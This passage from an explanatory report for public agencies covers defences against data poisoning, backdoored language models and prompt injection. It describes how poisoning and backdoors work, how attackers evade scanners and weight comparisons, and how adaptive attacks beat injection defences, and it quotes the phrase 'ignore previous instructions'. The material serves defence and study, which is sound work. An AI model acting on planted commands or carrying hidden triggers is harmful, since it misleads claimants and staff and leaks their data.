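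*UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026) reports, based on a freedom of information request, that the UK's Ministry of Defence leaves individual staff to verify information produced by AI. Without central tracking, the ministry would struggle to work out which documents had repeated an error if a poisoned source had misled an AI assistant.

Brazil's judicial council recommends that the national register of court AI show not only each system's name but also whether it reads outside documents, searches a document store or handles confidential data. The register would also record the results of past attack tests and the arrangements for responding to incidents. The council could then identify which courts are exposed to a new hidden-text technique without surveying each one after an attack has begun.

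## Safeguards against poisoned data

Poisoned data is usually easier to keep out of a system than to detect in a finished model, so most official advice focuses on the data. The main guidance is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency (NSA) issued in May with the FBI, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the cyber security centres of Australia, New Zealand and the UK. Its intended readers include federal agencies, according to CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025).

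The guidance recommends ten general practices: tracking where data came from, checking its integrity, signing changes, using trusted computing infrastructure, controlling access, encrypting data, storing it securely, protecting privacy, deleting data securely and reassessing risks. Some of these do little against poisoning. For example, encrypting a false record does not correct it. The guidance also gives detailed advice on the data supply chain, maliciously modified data and drift, which is the ordinary change in incoming data over time.

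### Provenance, hashes and signatures

Provenance is a record of where data came from and who has changed it. The NSA recommends keeping it in a signed database that allows new entries but no changes to old ones, so a correction appears beside the original. Developers should check the database's certificate before each training run. If the check fails, they should stop the run and audit the data.

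Provenance is most useful once someone suspects an attack. If an agency finds that one account filed poisoned claims, it can use provenance records to trace the account's other claims and every model trained on them. But provenance does not show whether a record is true, and adding it to an old case system can take a lot of work.

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short code that changes if the file changes. With the common function SHA-256, the code for "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the code for "Hello" begins 185f8db3. If an agency hashes its file of closed claims on Monday and an intruder changes one label from "fraudulent" to "honest" on Tuesday, a new hash on Wednesday won't match Monday's, so the agency will know that something in the file has changed.

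Now suppose a criminal group filed its poisoned claims a week earlier and staff marked them as honest. Monday's hash already covers those claims, so it still matches on Wednesday. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* warns that a hash can confirm that data matches its source but can't reveal changes made before publication. It is the New Zealand edition of guidance on AI supply chains that the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) and agencies from seven other countries updated in March 2026.

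An intruder who can replace both a file and its hash can hide a change to the file. Digital signatures make this harder because creating a valid signature requires a secret key. The NSA recommends that whoever changes a dataset sign the new version. The signature identifies who vouched for the data, though that person may be dishonest or mistaken. Hashing and signing need little computing power, and most of the effort goes into managing the keys.

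Hashes also protect against attackers who buy expired web domains listed in a public dataset, an attack the NSA says can cost as little as $60. If the publisher lists a hash for each item, developers can discard anything that no longer matches, although they will also lose pages that changed for harmless reasons. Hashes don't stop false Wikipedia edits timed to enter a snapshot, because the edits are already there when the publisher computes the hash. The guidance suggests taking snapshots in random order or freezing edits until someone has reviewed them.

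Ordinary web crawls have no trusted original to compare with, so the NSA suggests trusting an item only if it appears on many websites. That makes an attack harder, but networks such as Pravda repeat the same material on many sites, so repetition is weak evidence of truth. The guidance advises organisations that cannot check crawled data properly not to use it for now.

### Screening the data

NCSC-NZ recommends keeping outside data on isolated systems until automated tests have checked it. Screening software typically looks for outliers, which are records very different from the rest, and for duplicates or near-duplicates.

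An outlier check would probably catch the 25 claims that raised the fraud model's threshold in the earlier example, because they scored far higher than honest claims. If a group filed small, genuine claims containing an odd phrase, the claims would pass the same check, and only a search for repeated text would link them. Even that search could fail if the trigger were a style of writing instead of a fixed phrase.

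The main drawback of filtering is false alarms. Suppose a filter catches 20 of 25 poisoned claims and wrongly flags 1% of 10,000 honest ones. Staff then have 120 claims to check, of which 100 are honest. Deleting all 120 automatically would save staff time, but it would remove people with unusual circumstances from the training data, and the model might then assess such people less accurately.

Some poison may be impossible to screen out. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) adapted subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's text even when the text seems unrelated to that trait. Their attack survived 11 data-level defences, including having another model paraphrase every example. They report that knowing exactly how the attacker inserted the poison does not help a defender filter it out. An agency that trains on AI-written text therefore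 can't rely on screening alone and needs to know which model wrote the text.

The NSA also suggests adding clean data to dilute a small amount of poisoned data. This works in the threshold example, but Souly and colleagues showed after the guidance came out that it protects poorly against backdoors.

### Limiting who can add data

Access limits reduce the number of people and programs that can introduce poisoned data. NIST (2026), in a draft set of controls for predictive AI, suggests giving separate accounts to the programs that train, run and monitor a model. Each account should reach only the datasets it needs. That way, an intruder who takes over the public-facing service can't rewrite the training data. The limits require extra administration, and they don't stop an employee who has a legitimate reason to edit the data from poisoning it.

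A benefits agency can control which closed claims enter the training set, even though it can't stop the public from filing claims. For example, it can cap the number from any single address or representative. In the threshold example, a cap of five would reduce the shift from 0.8 to about 0.2, unless the attacker used several identities. However, five poisoned claims were enough to plant the backdoor in the same simple model, so a cap works better against general distortion than against a backdoor.

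Document stores need similar limits. If an assistant searches a shared drive that every employee can edit, any employee, or anyone who steals an employee's password, can change its answers. It is safer to give the assistant a separate collection that only a few people can add to.

Before the system indexes a document, a reviewer should also check where it came from, whether it is current and whether it contradicts existing guidance. The reviewer should read the text that the software extracts, because hidden white text is visible there. Staff can ask the assistant a fixed set of common questions before and after adding a document, and look into any answer that changes.

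A reviewer can still miss a plausible error, such as a deadline of 28 days instead of 30. Review also takes staff time and delays new guidance, and it is impractical for incoming email. An agency can keep unreviewed material in a separate index and exclude it when the assistant answers questions about rules or deadlines.

### Testing the finished model

Developers usually test a model on hold-out data, cases they kept out of training. If they choose these at random from the same claims as the training data, some of the poison will end up in the test. The test will then count the model as correct when it passes a poisoned claim. NCSC-NZ warns that a comparison is invalid if someone has tampered with the reference data. Different staff should therefore collect and control the hold-out cases, ideally using claims that investigators have checked in full, although these checks make the cases expensive.

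A clean hold-out set would reveal the raised fraud threshold but not a backdoor, because none of the test cases would contain the trigger. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) built about 800 backdoored language models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Their average accuracy on four general benchmarks stayed within about 2.5% of the average for matching clean models. Scores on one of them, a truthfulness test, changed by up to 10%, but a buyer would need a clean copy of the model to recognise the change.

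Monitoring a model in use can also miss poisoning. The NSA advises that gradual changes in performance probably mean drift, while abrupt ones are more likely to mean an attack. But an attacker can add poisoned data slowly, and a backdoor may cause no visible change until someone uses it.

### Scanning for backdoors

A scanner tries to find the trigger without knowing what it is. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe one that they developed at Microsoft. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that poisoned them:

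1. **Extract memorised text.** The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message. It generates 510 outputs with different settings, and these often contain poisoned examples, including the trigger.
2. **Find repeated strings.** Software searches the outputs for fragments that keep recurring.
3. **Score the candidates.** The scanner puts each fragment in front of ordinary prompts. A real trigger tends to make the output more predictable and very different from the usual answer, and the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt.
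4. **Test the best ten.** The scanner reports a backdoor if any of the ten changes the model's behaviour by more than a set amount.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed reply, and 5 of 6 with a backdoor that inserted security flaws into code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%.

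The scanner does not need the exact trigger, because part of it often activates the backdoor too. But the last step needs a way to measure the harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one measure for fixed replies and another for insecure code, so a backdoor that subtly worsened benefits advice would need a new measure. The tested models had at most 14 billion parameters and acquired their backdoors in fine-tuning, so the results don't show how well the scanner would find backdoors from poisoned web data. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using the scanner as part of a wider defence.

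Some poisoned models may not leak their poisoned examples. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise that they do, though not the whole scanner, on a backdoor that responds to users who seem obsessed with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 sampled outputs was related to the backdoor. Triggers based on meaning are difficult for other methods too. Qin, Hua and colleagues could reconstruct them in toy models but not in more realistic ones.

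Hughes and colleagues tried a more direct search that assumes the tester knows which harmful behaviour to look for. They inserted each of about 24,000 candidate tokens into about 150 prompts, making 3.6 million prompts per model. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack. However, they had included the trigger among the candidates, which a real tester might not think to do. The search also produced many false leads. In one model, 97% of random candidates changed a safety label from "unsafe" to "safe", so the trigger's first place there meant little.

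### Comparing a model with an earlier version

An agency that fine-tunes a model can compare the model's weights, or parameters, from before and after to check what changed. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) converted such differences into ranked lists of words. If fine-tuning had taught a model to mention whales after a trigger, "whale" should appear near the top.

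The researchers' best method put a revealing word among the first ten in 11 of 12 settings. However, they knew which word to look for, and an auditor would not. They describe their score as a way to compare methods, not as a detector. All the models came from one base model with 4 billion parameters.

Attackers can also evade these comparisons. Methods that compare outputs or internal activity on ordinary text failed when the attacker trained the backdoored model to behave like the original on clean inputs. Rearranging the model's internal units hid the backdoor from methods that compare weights. Petrowitsch and colleagues found no method that withstood both techniques. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovered part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models without running the models. However, attacks designed against the method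 defeated it. A clean result from any of these tests therefore reduces suspicion but does not rule out a backdoor.

### Recovering from poisoning

Deleting poisoned records does not repair a model already trained on them, because the model's parameters stay the same. In the threshold example, the threshold stays at 5.8 even if the agency deletes all 25 poisoned claims. It returns to 5 only when the agency recalculates it from the remaining data.

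To recover from poisoning, the agency first stops retraining, blocks the account or data feed that supplied the poison, and keeps a copy of the poisoned records, which may contain the trigger needed to test a repair. It then rolls back to a version of the model trained before the poison arrived. NCSC-NZ recommends a registry of approved versions, and the agency also needs provenance records to know which data each version was trained on. An older version may be less accurate on recent cases. If no clean version exists, staff may have to make the decisions themselves temporarily.

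Retraining on clean data works best from a clean starting point, because further training on clean claims would leave the backdoor in the simple fraud model unchanged. Retraining a small fraud model from scratch takes little computing power, but for a large language model, only the supplier is likely to have the resources.

Unlearning methods try to remove a behaviour without full retraining, with mixed results. Hughes and colleagues tested pruning, which deletes parts of a model. When they removed half the attention heads, the components that relate words to one another, the success rate of backdoors that unlock harmful answers fell from about 21% to 10%. However, the pruned models kept only about three-quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. For a backdoor that made answers negative, pruning half of certain components reduced the success rate from 46% to about 26%. When they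 pruned 90%, the backdoor's success rate rose to 61–81%, and the general knowledge score fell to the level of guessing.

Ordinary safety training does not reliably remove backdoors from a poisoned model, but *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a specialised form of adversarial training reduced them in tests where the trigger was unknown. If a clean earlier version of the model is available, an agency should use it instead of a repaired one.

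A poisoned document store is much easier to repair than a poisoned model, because the model was not trained on it. Staff delete the document, its chunks and vectors, and any saved answers or memory notes based on it. If the system logs which chunks it used for each answer, the agency can also find and contact people who received false information. If a fraud model was poisoned, the agency has to reopen the affected decisions.

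### What an agency that only buys models can do

Some buyers can only send prompts to a model and read its outputs, which is the situation *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) assumes. They can't run Microsoft's scanner, because it needs the model's files. An agency that downloads an open-weight model has those files, so it has more options.

| Measure | Model used through a supplier's service | Downloaded model |
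|---|---|---|
| Check the training data | Depends on the supplier's evidence | Depends on what the developer publishes |
| Check the model file's hash or signature | No | Yes, if the developer publishes one |
| Test on the agency's own hold-out cases | Yes | Yes |
| Scan for backdoors | Only the supplier can | Yes |
| Compare weights with an earlier version | Only the supplier can | Yes, if that version is public |
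| Roll back | Only if the supplier keeps old versions available | Yes, if the agency keeps a copy |
| Control and repair the document store | Yes, if the agency manages it | Yes |

A matching hash confirms that the agency has received the developer's file, but the model could still contain backdoors. NCSC-NZ also recommends file formats that hold only weights, because other formats can run malicious code when someone opens the model.

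The NSA advises buyers to consider requiring a formal certificate that a model's training data contained no known compromised data. A supplier could honestly sign one even if the training data contained poisoned data that nobody had discovered. Test results showing how well the supplier's filters work would be better evidence, and an agency can ask for them in the contract.

Buyers can also test for triggers that would single them out, like the company name in the file paths that Hu and colleagues used. An agency could run the same tasks with its own name and with an invented name in the prompts and file paths, then compare the results. It would need to work in an isolated environment and repeat each task many times, because a backdoored agent may misbehave only occasionally.

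## Safeguards against prompt injection

An agency can choose which records it trains a model on, but it can't stop strangers from sending it email. Safeguards against prompt injection therefore have to assume that some planted instructions will reach the model. Some safeguards make the model less likely to follow those instructions, and others limit what the system can do if the model follows them.

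### Training models to rank instructions

Developers train models to weigh instructions by their source. The operator's system prompt usually ranks highest, followed by the user's request. Text that arrives through a tool, such as an email or a web page, ranks lowest, and the model should treat it only as information. To teach this ranking, developers give the model examples in which the sources conflict and reward it for following the higher-ranked one.

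For example, a caseworker might ask for a summary of a claim, and the claim might contain an instruction to mark it as urgent. A model that has learned the ranking summarises the claim and does not change its priority.

*Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that this training reduces a model's usefulness only slightly when the developer does it well. However, the training requires access to the model's parameters, so an agency that uses a commercial model through a supplier's service depends on the training the supplier has done.

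### Marking outside content

An agency's own developers can mark outside text to help the model recognise it as data. Microsoft researchers called this "spotlighting" in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024). They tried three versions: putting delimiters around the text, inserting a marker throughout it, and encoding it. The developers then use the system prompt to tell the model not to follow any instructions in the marked text.

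Google used the second version to protect Gemini's handling of email. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes software that inserts a special token every eight characters into the sender, subject and body. With "^" as the token, "Please send the case file" becomes "Please s^end the ^case fil^e".

The researchers found that the method works mainly by breaking up the tokens in the attacker's command, which makes the model less likely to act on it. The model could still summarise the email almost as well as before. They expected the method to work poorly in some languages, which matters to an agency that accepts letters in many languages.

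Marking is cheap and worth doing, but it only changes the odds. The marked text still enters the same prompt as the operator's instructions.

### Filtering out commands

A filter inspects outside text before the main model reads it. The simplest kind blocks known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". David C warns against relying on this, because an attacker can reword a command in endless ways.

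More advanced filters use a language model. Some reject any text that seems to contain an injection, but they also tend to reject harmless text. Wang and colleagues trained a small model, DataFilter, to delete the injected commands and keep the rest. Ordinary documents often contain commands too. For example, one email in AgentDojo, the set of simulated workplaces that CAISI used, is a harmless to-do list for the week. DataFilter therefore reads the user's request along with the document and removes only commands that look malicious or are unrelated to the request.

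Averaged over several benchmarks, DataFilter reduced the attack success rate from more than 40% to about 2% and lowered the model's usefulness by about 1%. With prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the outside text, the attack success rate was 22.8%.

Wang and colleagues did not test DataFilter against attacks optimised by computer to beat it, and they acknowledge that the strongest attackers can break every existing defence. An agency's mail may also be harder to filter than a benchmark, because claimants' letters consist largely of requests.

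### What happens when attackers adapt

Low success rates like these usually come from tests in which the attacker knew nothing about the defence. In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations published *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which tested 12 defences against attackers who knew about them. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The developers of most of these defences had originally reported rates near zero.

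Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching allowed as few as 1% of AgentDojo's standard attacks to succeed, but adaptive attacks succeeded against both more than 95% of the time. Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition in which more than 500 people found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on prompt sandwiching. Defences that relied on training a model against known attacks also failed.

Some of the 12 defences were meant to stop jailbreaks, and Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers far more computing power than an aggrieved claimant is likely to have, so marking and filtering may still help against casual attacks. But the results do show that a vendor's success rate means little unless the test used adaptive attacks. David C similarly advises buyers to be wary of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

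### Least privilege

Limits outside the model apply whether or not the model detects an attack. The oldest is least privilege, which means giving a program only the access it needs for its task. If an agent that sorts incoming mail has no tool for changing payment details, no wording in an email can make it change them.

The restriction has to be enforced in ordinary software, because a system prompt that forbids an action is only more text. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) tested this with seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls what other programs can do). The study ran AgentDojo's attacks on agents that used the same model and system prompt and were shown the same full list of tools. In one set-up, the kernel let the agent call only some of those tools. Attacks succeeded 6–7% of the time with this restriction and 46–49% without it.

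The model was no better at resisting attacks in the restricted set-up, so the whole improvement came from the kernel. The attacks that still succeeded presumably used tools the agent was allowed to call. For example, an agent that sends letters needs a tool for sending them, and an attacker can try to misuse that tool.

### Matching privileges to whoever wrote the text

Fixed permissions don't work well for an assistant that handles both a manager's instructions and a stranger's email. David C recommends that a language model's privileges drop to those of the person whose text it is processing, a rule taken from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista.

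If the prompt contains text from several people, the assistant should keep only the privileges they all have. In symbols, its permissions are

P = P(user) ∩ P(author 1) ∩ P(author 2) ∩ …,

where P(x) is the set of actions that person x may take. A benefits agency could apply the rule to a caseworker's mailbox assistant like this:

| Text in the prompt | What the assistant may do |
|---|---|
| Only the caseworker's request | Anything the caseworker may do, such as searching case files and sending email |
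| The request and a colleague's email | Only what both of them may do |
| The request and an email from a claimant whose identity the agency has verified | Read that claimant's own case and prepare a change for staff to check |
| The request and a stranger's email | Show the caseworker a summary of the email |

The rule would have blocked the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Once the attacker's email was in the prompt, Copilot could not have searched the employee's files, because the attacker had no right to read them. If the files had been in the prompt first, the software would have had to keep the email out.

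The sender's address is weak evidence of who wrote an email, because attackers can forge addresses and colleagues forward messages from outside. The model's privileges must stay low for as long as untrusted text, or anything the model wrote after reading it, remains in the prompt or in long-term memory.

The main drawback is inconvenience, because an assistant that has read a stranger's email can no longer look up the related case or send a reply. The caseworker can work around this safely by reading the summary and then asking for the next step in a new session that doesn't contain the email. But if the caseworker pastes the email into the new session, the software will treat the stranger's words as the caseworker's own.

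### Separating the part that reads from the part that acts

Developers can keep an assistant more useful by dividing it into parts. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to do this. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

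| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker may still manage |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Cause the wrong choice from the list |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads any outside text | Change the content of a planned email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get one document wrongly classified |
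| Dual LLM | One model reads outside text but has no tools, while another uses tools but never sees the text | Supply a false value, such as a wrong address |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and passes outside text to models without tools | Change the content that the program handles |
| Context-minimisation | The software removes the user's words before the model writes its reply | Influence the step that comes before the removal |

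The paper applies the patterns to ten example systems, several of which resemble government uses. For a tool that screens job applicants, it suggests the map-reduce or dual LLM pattern. In the earlier CV example, a separate model would read each CV and return only a score. A command hidden in a CV could raise that candidate's score, but it could not lower a rival's or make the system send an email.

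These patterns suit tasks with predictable steps, which make up much of an agency's work. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that each pattern deliberately prevents the agent from solving arbitrary tasks. They argue from the structure of the designs and do not report success rates, so the paper offers no guarantee if a developer implements a pattern badly.

### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich described in 2025, is the best-known version of the code-then-execute pattern. Suppose a caseworker tells the assistant, "Send Ms Byrne the appeal form at the address in her latest email." A system built this way would handle the request in four steps:

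1. **Making the plan.** One model sees only the caseworker's request and writes a short program. The program fetches Ms Byrne's latest email, extracts the address and sends the form to it. The model has not seen the email, so nothing in the email can add a step.
2. **Reading the email.** The program passes the email to a second model, which has no tools and returns only the address. The planning model never sees the address and refers to it by a name, as in algebra.
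3. **Tagging the data.** The software that runs the program labels every value with its origin. It labels the form as an agency document and the address as coming from an outside email. A value that the program computes from other values inherits their labels.
4. **Checking the policy.** Before each tool call, ordinary code compares the labels with rules that the agency has written. One rule might allow a blank form to go to any address but a case file to go only to an address already on record. If a call breaks a rule, the software blocks it or asks the caseworker.

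Suppose an attacker forges the email and adds a command to send the whole case file as well. The command has no effect because the program contains no such step. The attacker can still put a false address in the email, which would send a blank form to the wrong person. If the caseworker had asked the assistant to send the case file, the fixed plan would not have kept the file from going to the false address, but the policy check would have stopped the call because the address came from an outside email.

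The design protects actions much better than it protects content. If the caseworker asks for a summary of the email, a planted command can still distort the summary, because the second model has to read the email to write it.

The loss of usefulness comes mainly from the fixed plan. On AgentDojo, as in an office, some legitimate tasks depend on text the agent has not yet read. For example, a caseworker may ask an assistant to do whatever a manager's email requests, but a planner that can't see the email can't list the steps. Wang and colleagues say that current designs of this general type significantly reduce usefulness in such cases and take a lot of work to build. They were promoting a rival defence, but the loss of usefulness follows from the design itself. An agency would also have to write the policies and keep them up to date. If the policies are too strict, staff will face constant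 interruptions, and if they are too loose, the labels will provide little protection.

### Blocking the ways out

An agency can also remove one part of Willison's "lethal trifecta" by closing the routes through which data can leave.

Email is the most obvious way for data to leak, and an agency can restrict it to approved recipients. Data can also leak through links and images in the assistant's answer, web searches that include private text, and calls to other suppliers' services. The safest setting is to display answers as plain text and load nothing from outside. Staff then lose clickable links to sources, although the software can add links to the agency's own documents without involving the model.

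Lists of approved websites need regular checks, because an approved service may pass data on, as in EchoLeak. Blocking these routes does not prevent harm inside the system, such as a deleted record or a false payment.

### Human approval and its limits

Many agents ask a person to approve risky actions. In principle this is a strong safeguard, because a caseworker can spot that a refund makes no sense even if it passed every technical check. However, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded staff may approve unsafe actions, and that constant confirmation removes much of the benefit of automation.

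Most people would start to click "approve" without reading if almost every request they saw was harmless. Suppose a caseworker approves 200 actions a day, at ten seconds each, and an attacker succeeds in proposing one malicious action a month. The caseworker would spend 33 minutes a day on approvals and, in 20 working days, would see 4,000 requests, 3,999 of them harmless.

The request may also give the caseworker too little information to judge it. "Send form to j.byrne@example.com" looks the same whether the address came from the agency's records or from a forged email. Labels like those in CaMeL could help by showing where each detail came from.

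The system should require a caseworker's approval only for a few actions that are serious or hard to reverse, such as changing bank details, releasing a case file or deleting records. Other actions need automatic limits. Approval is more reliable if the caseworker has to do something that requires attention, such as comparing the new bank details with the claimant's signed form.

A second AI system can also handle routine approvals. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, now defaults to auto mode, in which a classifier blocks tool calls that look dangerous. The classifier isn't subject to fatigue, but like any filter, it can miss an attack designed to evade it.

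### How well current models resist

The most detailed recent figures come from Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the company's published report on how it tested the model. The card covers five tests, each with a different kind of attacker. In the table, "safeguards" means the extra protection Anthropic places around the model. For coding and computer use, the safeguards are probes that check the results of tool calls for injected commands. For browsing, the safeguard is auto mode, which combines the probes with the classifier.

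| Test | Attempts allowed | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known attacks, 37 scenarios | Up to 15 | 1.0% chance that at least one attempt works | Not reported |
| Coding, older attacker, 40 scenarios | 200 per scenario | 9.3% of attempts, 31 scenarios | 2.1% of attempts, 18 scenarios |
| Coding, stronger attacker, same 40 scenarios | 200 per scenario | 56.9% of attempts, 38 scenarios | 12.8% of attempts, 36 scenarios |
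| Operating a computer through its screen, 14 scenarios | 200 per scenario | 0.07% of attempts, 2 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, 2 scenarios |
| Browsing the web, 110 scenarios | 10 per scenario | 2.6% of attempts, 10 scenarios | No attempts |

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, ran the first test with 1,804 attacks from its public competitions. Fable 5.1 did much better than models from other developers. The best of those, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a 9.2% chance of failing within 15 attempts, and for most the chance was between 24% and 53%. But the attacks were written before the test and stayed fixed, and the same Gemini model did far worse against Google DeepMind's teams of AI agents, which could refine their attacks.

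The coding tests show the same effect within a single system card. The older attacker succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 2.7% of attempts and the stronger one in 90.9%, although neither the model nor the 40 scenarios had changed. The probes reduced the stronger attacker's success rate to 18.2%, but it still succeeded at least once in every scenario. Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model, resisted the stronger attacker much better than Opus 5 did, with attacks succeeding in 19.5% of attempts.

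Anthropic describes the stronger attacker as a stress test. Gray Swan had trained it on the same 40 scenarios it then attacked, while a real attacker wouldn't know an agency's set-up. No attack succeeded in the browsing test, but that result may understate the risk, because the attacks had worked against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and nobody adapted them to Fable 5.1 or to auto mode.

The coding results also depend on which model answers. When Anthropic's classifiers flag a request to Fable 5.1 as possibly involving cyberattacks, they pass it to the older Claude Opus 4.8. In the stronger coding test, Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of requests, including every one in which an attack succeeded. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered. This may be partly because the classifiers had already diverted the most dangerous attacks. An agency therefore needs figures for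 the whole service it is buying, including any substitute models.

Anthropic has since released newer models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test the company published. Digital Matters' blog post *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) says the model resists commands in web pages and tool results better, but is weaker against text that staff paste in themselves, as many caseworkers do. In October, Pogorelec's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reported an improvement in Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model meant for quick, repetitive work such as sorting post. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successor to Fable 5.1.

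In OpenAI's August figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it has since replaced, about 0.05% of direct prompt injection attacks succeeded, compared with 3.77% of indirect ones, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Different attackers may explain part of the gap, but a chatbot's good score against hostile users is still weak evidence of how it will handle hostile documents. OpenAI's figures cannot be compared with Anthropic's because each company used its own scenarios and attackers.

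### Whether better models are enough

Some developers argue that models are becoming resistant enough to make the risk tolerable. Willison (2026) quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who in July called Opus 5 "very hard to prompt inject successfully". Resistance has improved. In February, VentureBeat reported that attackers given 200 attempts at Claude Opus 4.6 in a screen-based test succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them. In September's screen-based test, attackers given 200 attempts per scenario succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 2 of 14 scenarios, or 14%.

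Better resistance to prompt injection also prevents some harms that limits on tools can't. A planted command can distort a summary whatever the model's permissions, but a model that ignores the command will write an accurate one. Resistance also protects staff who have never heard of prompt injection, without making the system less convenient to use.

The argument against relying on the model's own resistance is that a better attacker can overcome it. Cherny made his remark about Opus 5 two months before Anthropic published the test in which 90.9% of attempts against that model succeeded. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it unlikely that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while both the agents and their defences rely on the current kind of language model. David C advises designers to concentrate on safeguards that don't use a language model. He adds that a language model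 may be the wrong tool for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

Limits outside the model can fail too. EchoLeak bypassed several because of gaps in how Microsoft had configured them. But engineers can usually find and close such a gap permanently, as Microsoft did, whereas retraining a model only makes the next attack less likely to succeed.

The stronger evidence therefore supports limits set outside the model for any action that could do serious harm. How much an agency can rely on the model depends on the worst thing the system can do. If an assistant can only summarise letters for a caseworker who also reads them, a resistant model with marking and a filter may be enough. An agent that can change a claimant's bank details needs a check it can't bypass, such as confirmation through the claimant's own account, however well the model scores.

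## Taking both threats through an ISO 27001 risk assessment

The safeguards an assistant needs depend on what it can read and change, so an agency has to choose them for each system through the risk assessment that ISO/IEC 27001 requires.

A hypothetical benefits office has bought an assistant built on a commercial language model. The assistant reads claimants' letters, searches policy documents, drafts replies and can edit case records. Caseworkers check every reply before they send it, but the assistant's edits to case records take effect immediately.

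The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Security, Cybersecurity and Privacy Protection* (2023) reproduces the 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 27001 unchanged, including every clause the office must follow. The standard numbers its clauses and Annex A controls separately, so clause 8.2 covers repeating the risk assessment, while control 8.2 covers privileged access.

### Scope and interested parties

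Clause 4.1 requires the office to identify the circumstances that affect its security. In this case, the office has to accept letters from anyone who claims a benefit, its supplier can replace the model, and its caseworkers have little time to check drafts.

Under clause 4.2, the office lists the interested parties, their requirements, and which requirements the ISMS will address. Claimants need correct payments, accurate deadlines and privacy. Appeal tribunals need case records they can rely on, and the data protection authority expects the office to obey the law. Caseworkers want faster drafts, but the office leaves that requirement to the team that runs the service.

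Clause 4.3 requires the office to set the boundary of its information security management system. The office includes the assistant's software, its instructions, the document store, the logs and the account the assistant uses to reach case records. The model runs on the supplier's computers, outside the boundary, but the office still has to consider its dependence on the supplier. If the office had drawn the boundary around its own servers, it would have left out most of the assistant.

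Top management assigns responsibilities under clause 5. In this office, the head of operations owns the risks from both attacks because that person is accountable for wrong payments and can switch the assistant off. The IT manager runs many of the controls but has no authority to decide how much harm to claimants is tolerable.

### Listing the assets

The asset inventory appears in Annex A as control 5.9, but clause 6.1.2, on risk assessment, does not mention it. According to ANSI, the US standards institute, the companion guidance, ISO/IEC 27005, contrasts two ways of finding risks. One starts from events, such as a letter that causes a false edit, and the other starts from assets and what could happen to each. The office uses both, because few people would think of a system prompt as an asset unless they were listing assets.

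| Asset | Owner | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Case records | Head of operations | Caseworkers and the assistant |
| Claimants' letters | Post room manager | Anyone who writes to the office |
| Policy documents and their search index | Head of policy | 60 staff who can edit the shared drive |
| System prompt | Service manager | Two developers |
| Language model | Supplier manager | The supplier |
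| The assistant's account and access keys | IT security manager | Three administrators |
| Saved notes and activity logs | Service manager | The assistant and three administrators |

The last column shows where each attack could begin. Anyone can plant a command in a letter, and 60 people can plant a false policy document. The list also raises the question of why the assistant can edit records. The developers gave it that permission during a trial and never removed it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes this as the usual origin of "excessive agency", the gap between what a system was meant to do and what its permissions allow.

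### Setting the criteria first

Clause 6.1.2 requires the office to set criteria for accepting risk. The office should set them before estimating any risks, because staff may otherwise be tempted to move the limits to fit the results. The standard lets each organisation choose its own limits, and this office chooses three.

| Impact | Meaning | Highest acceptable chance in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Staff correct the error before it affects a claimant | No limit, but staff count the cases |
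| Serious | A wrong payment, wrong advice or a leak affects up to ten households | 10% |
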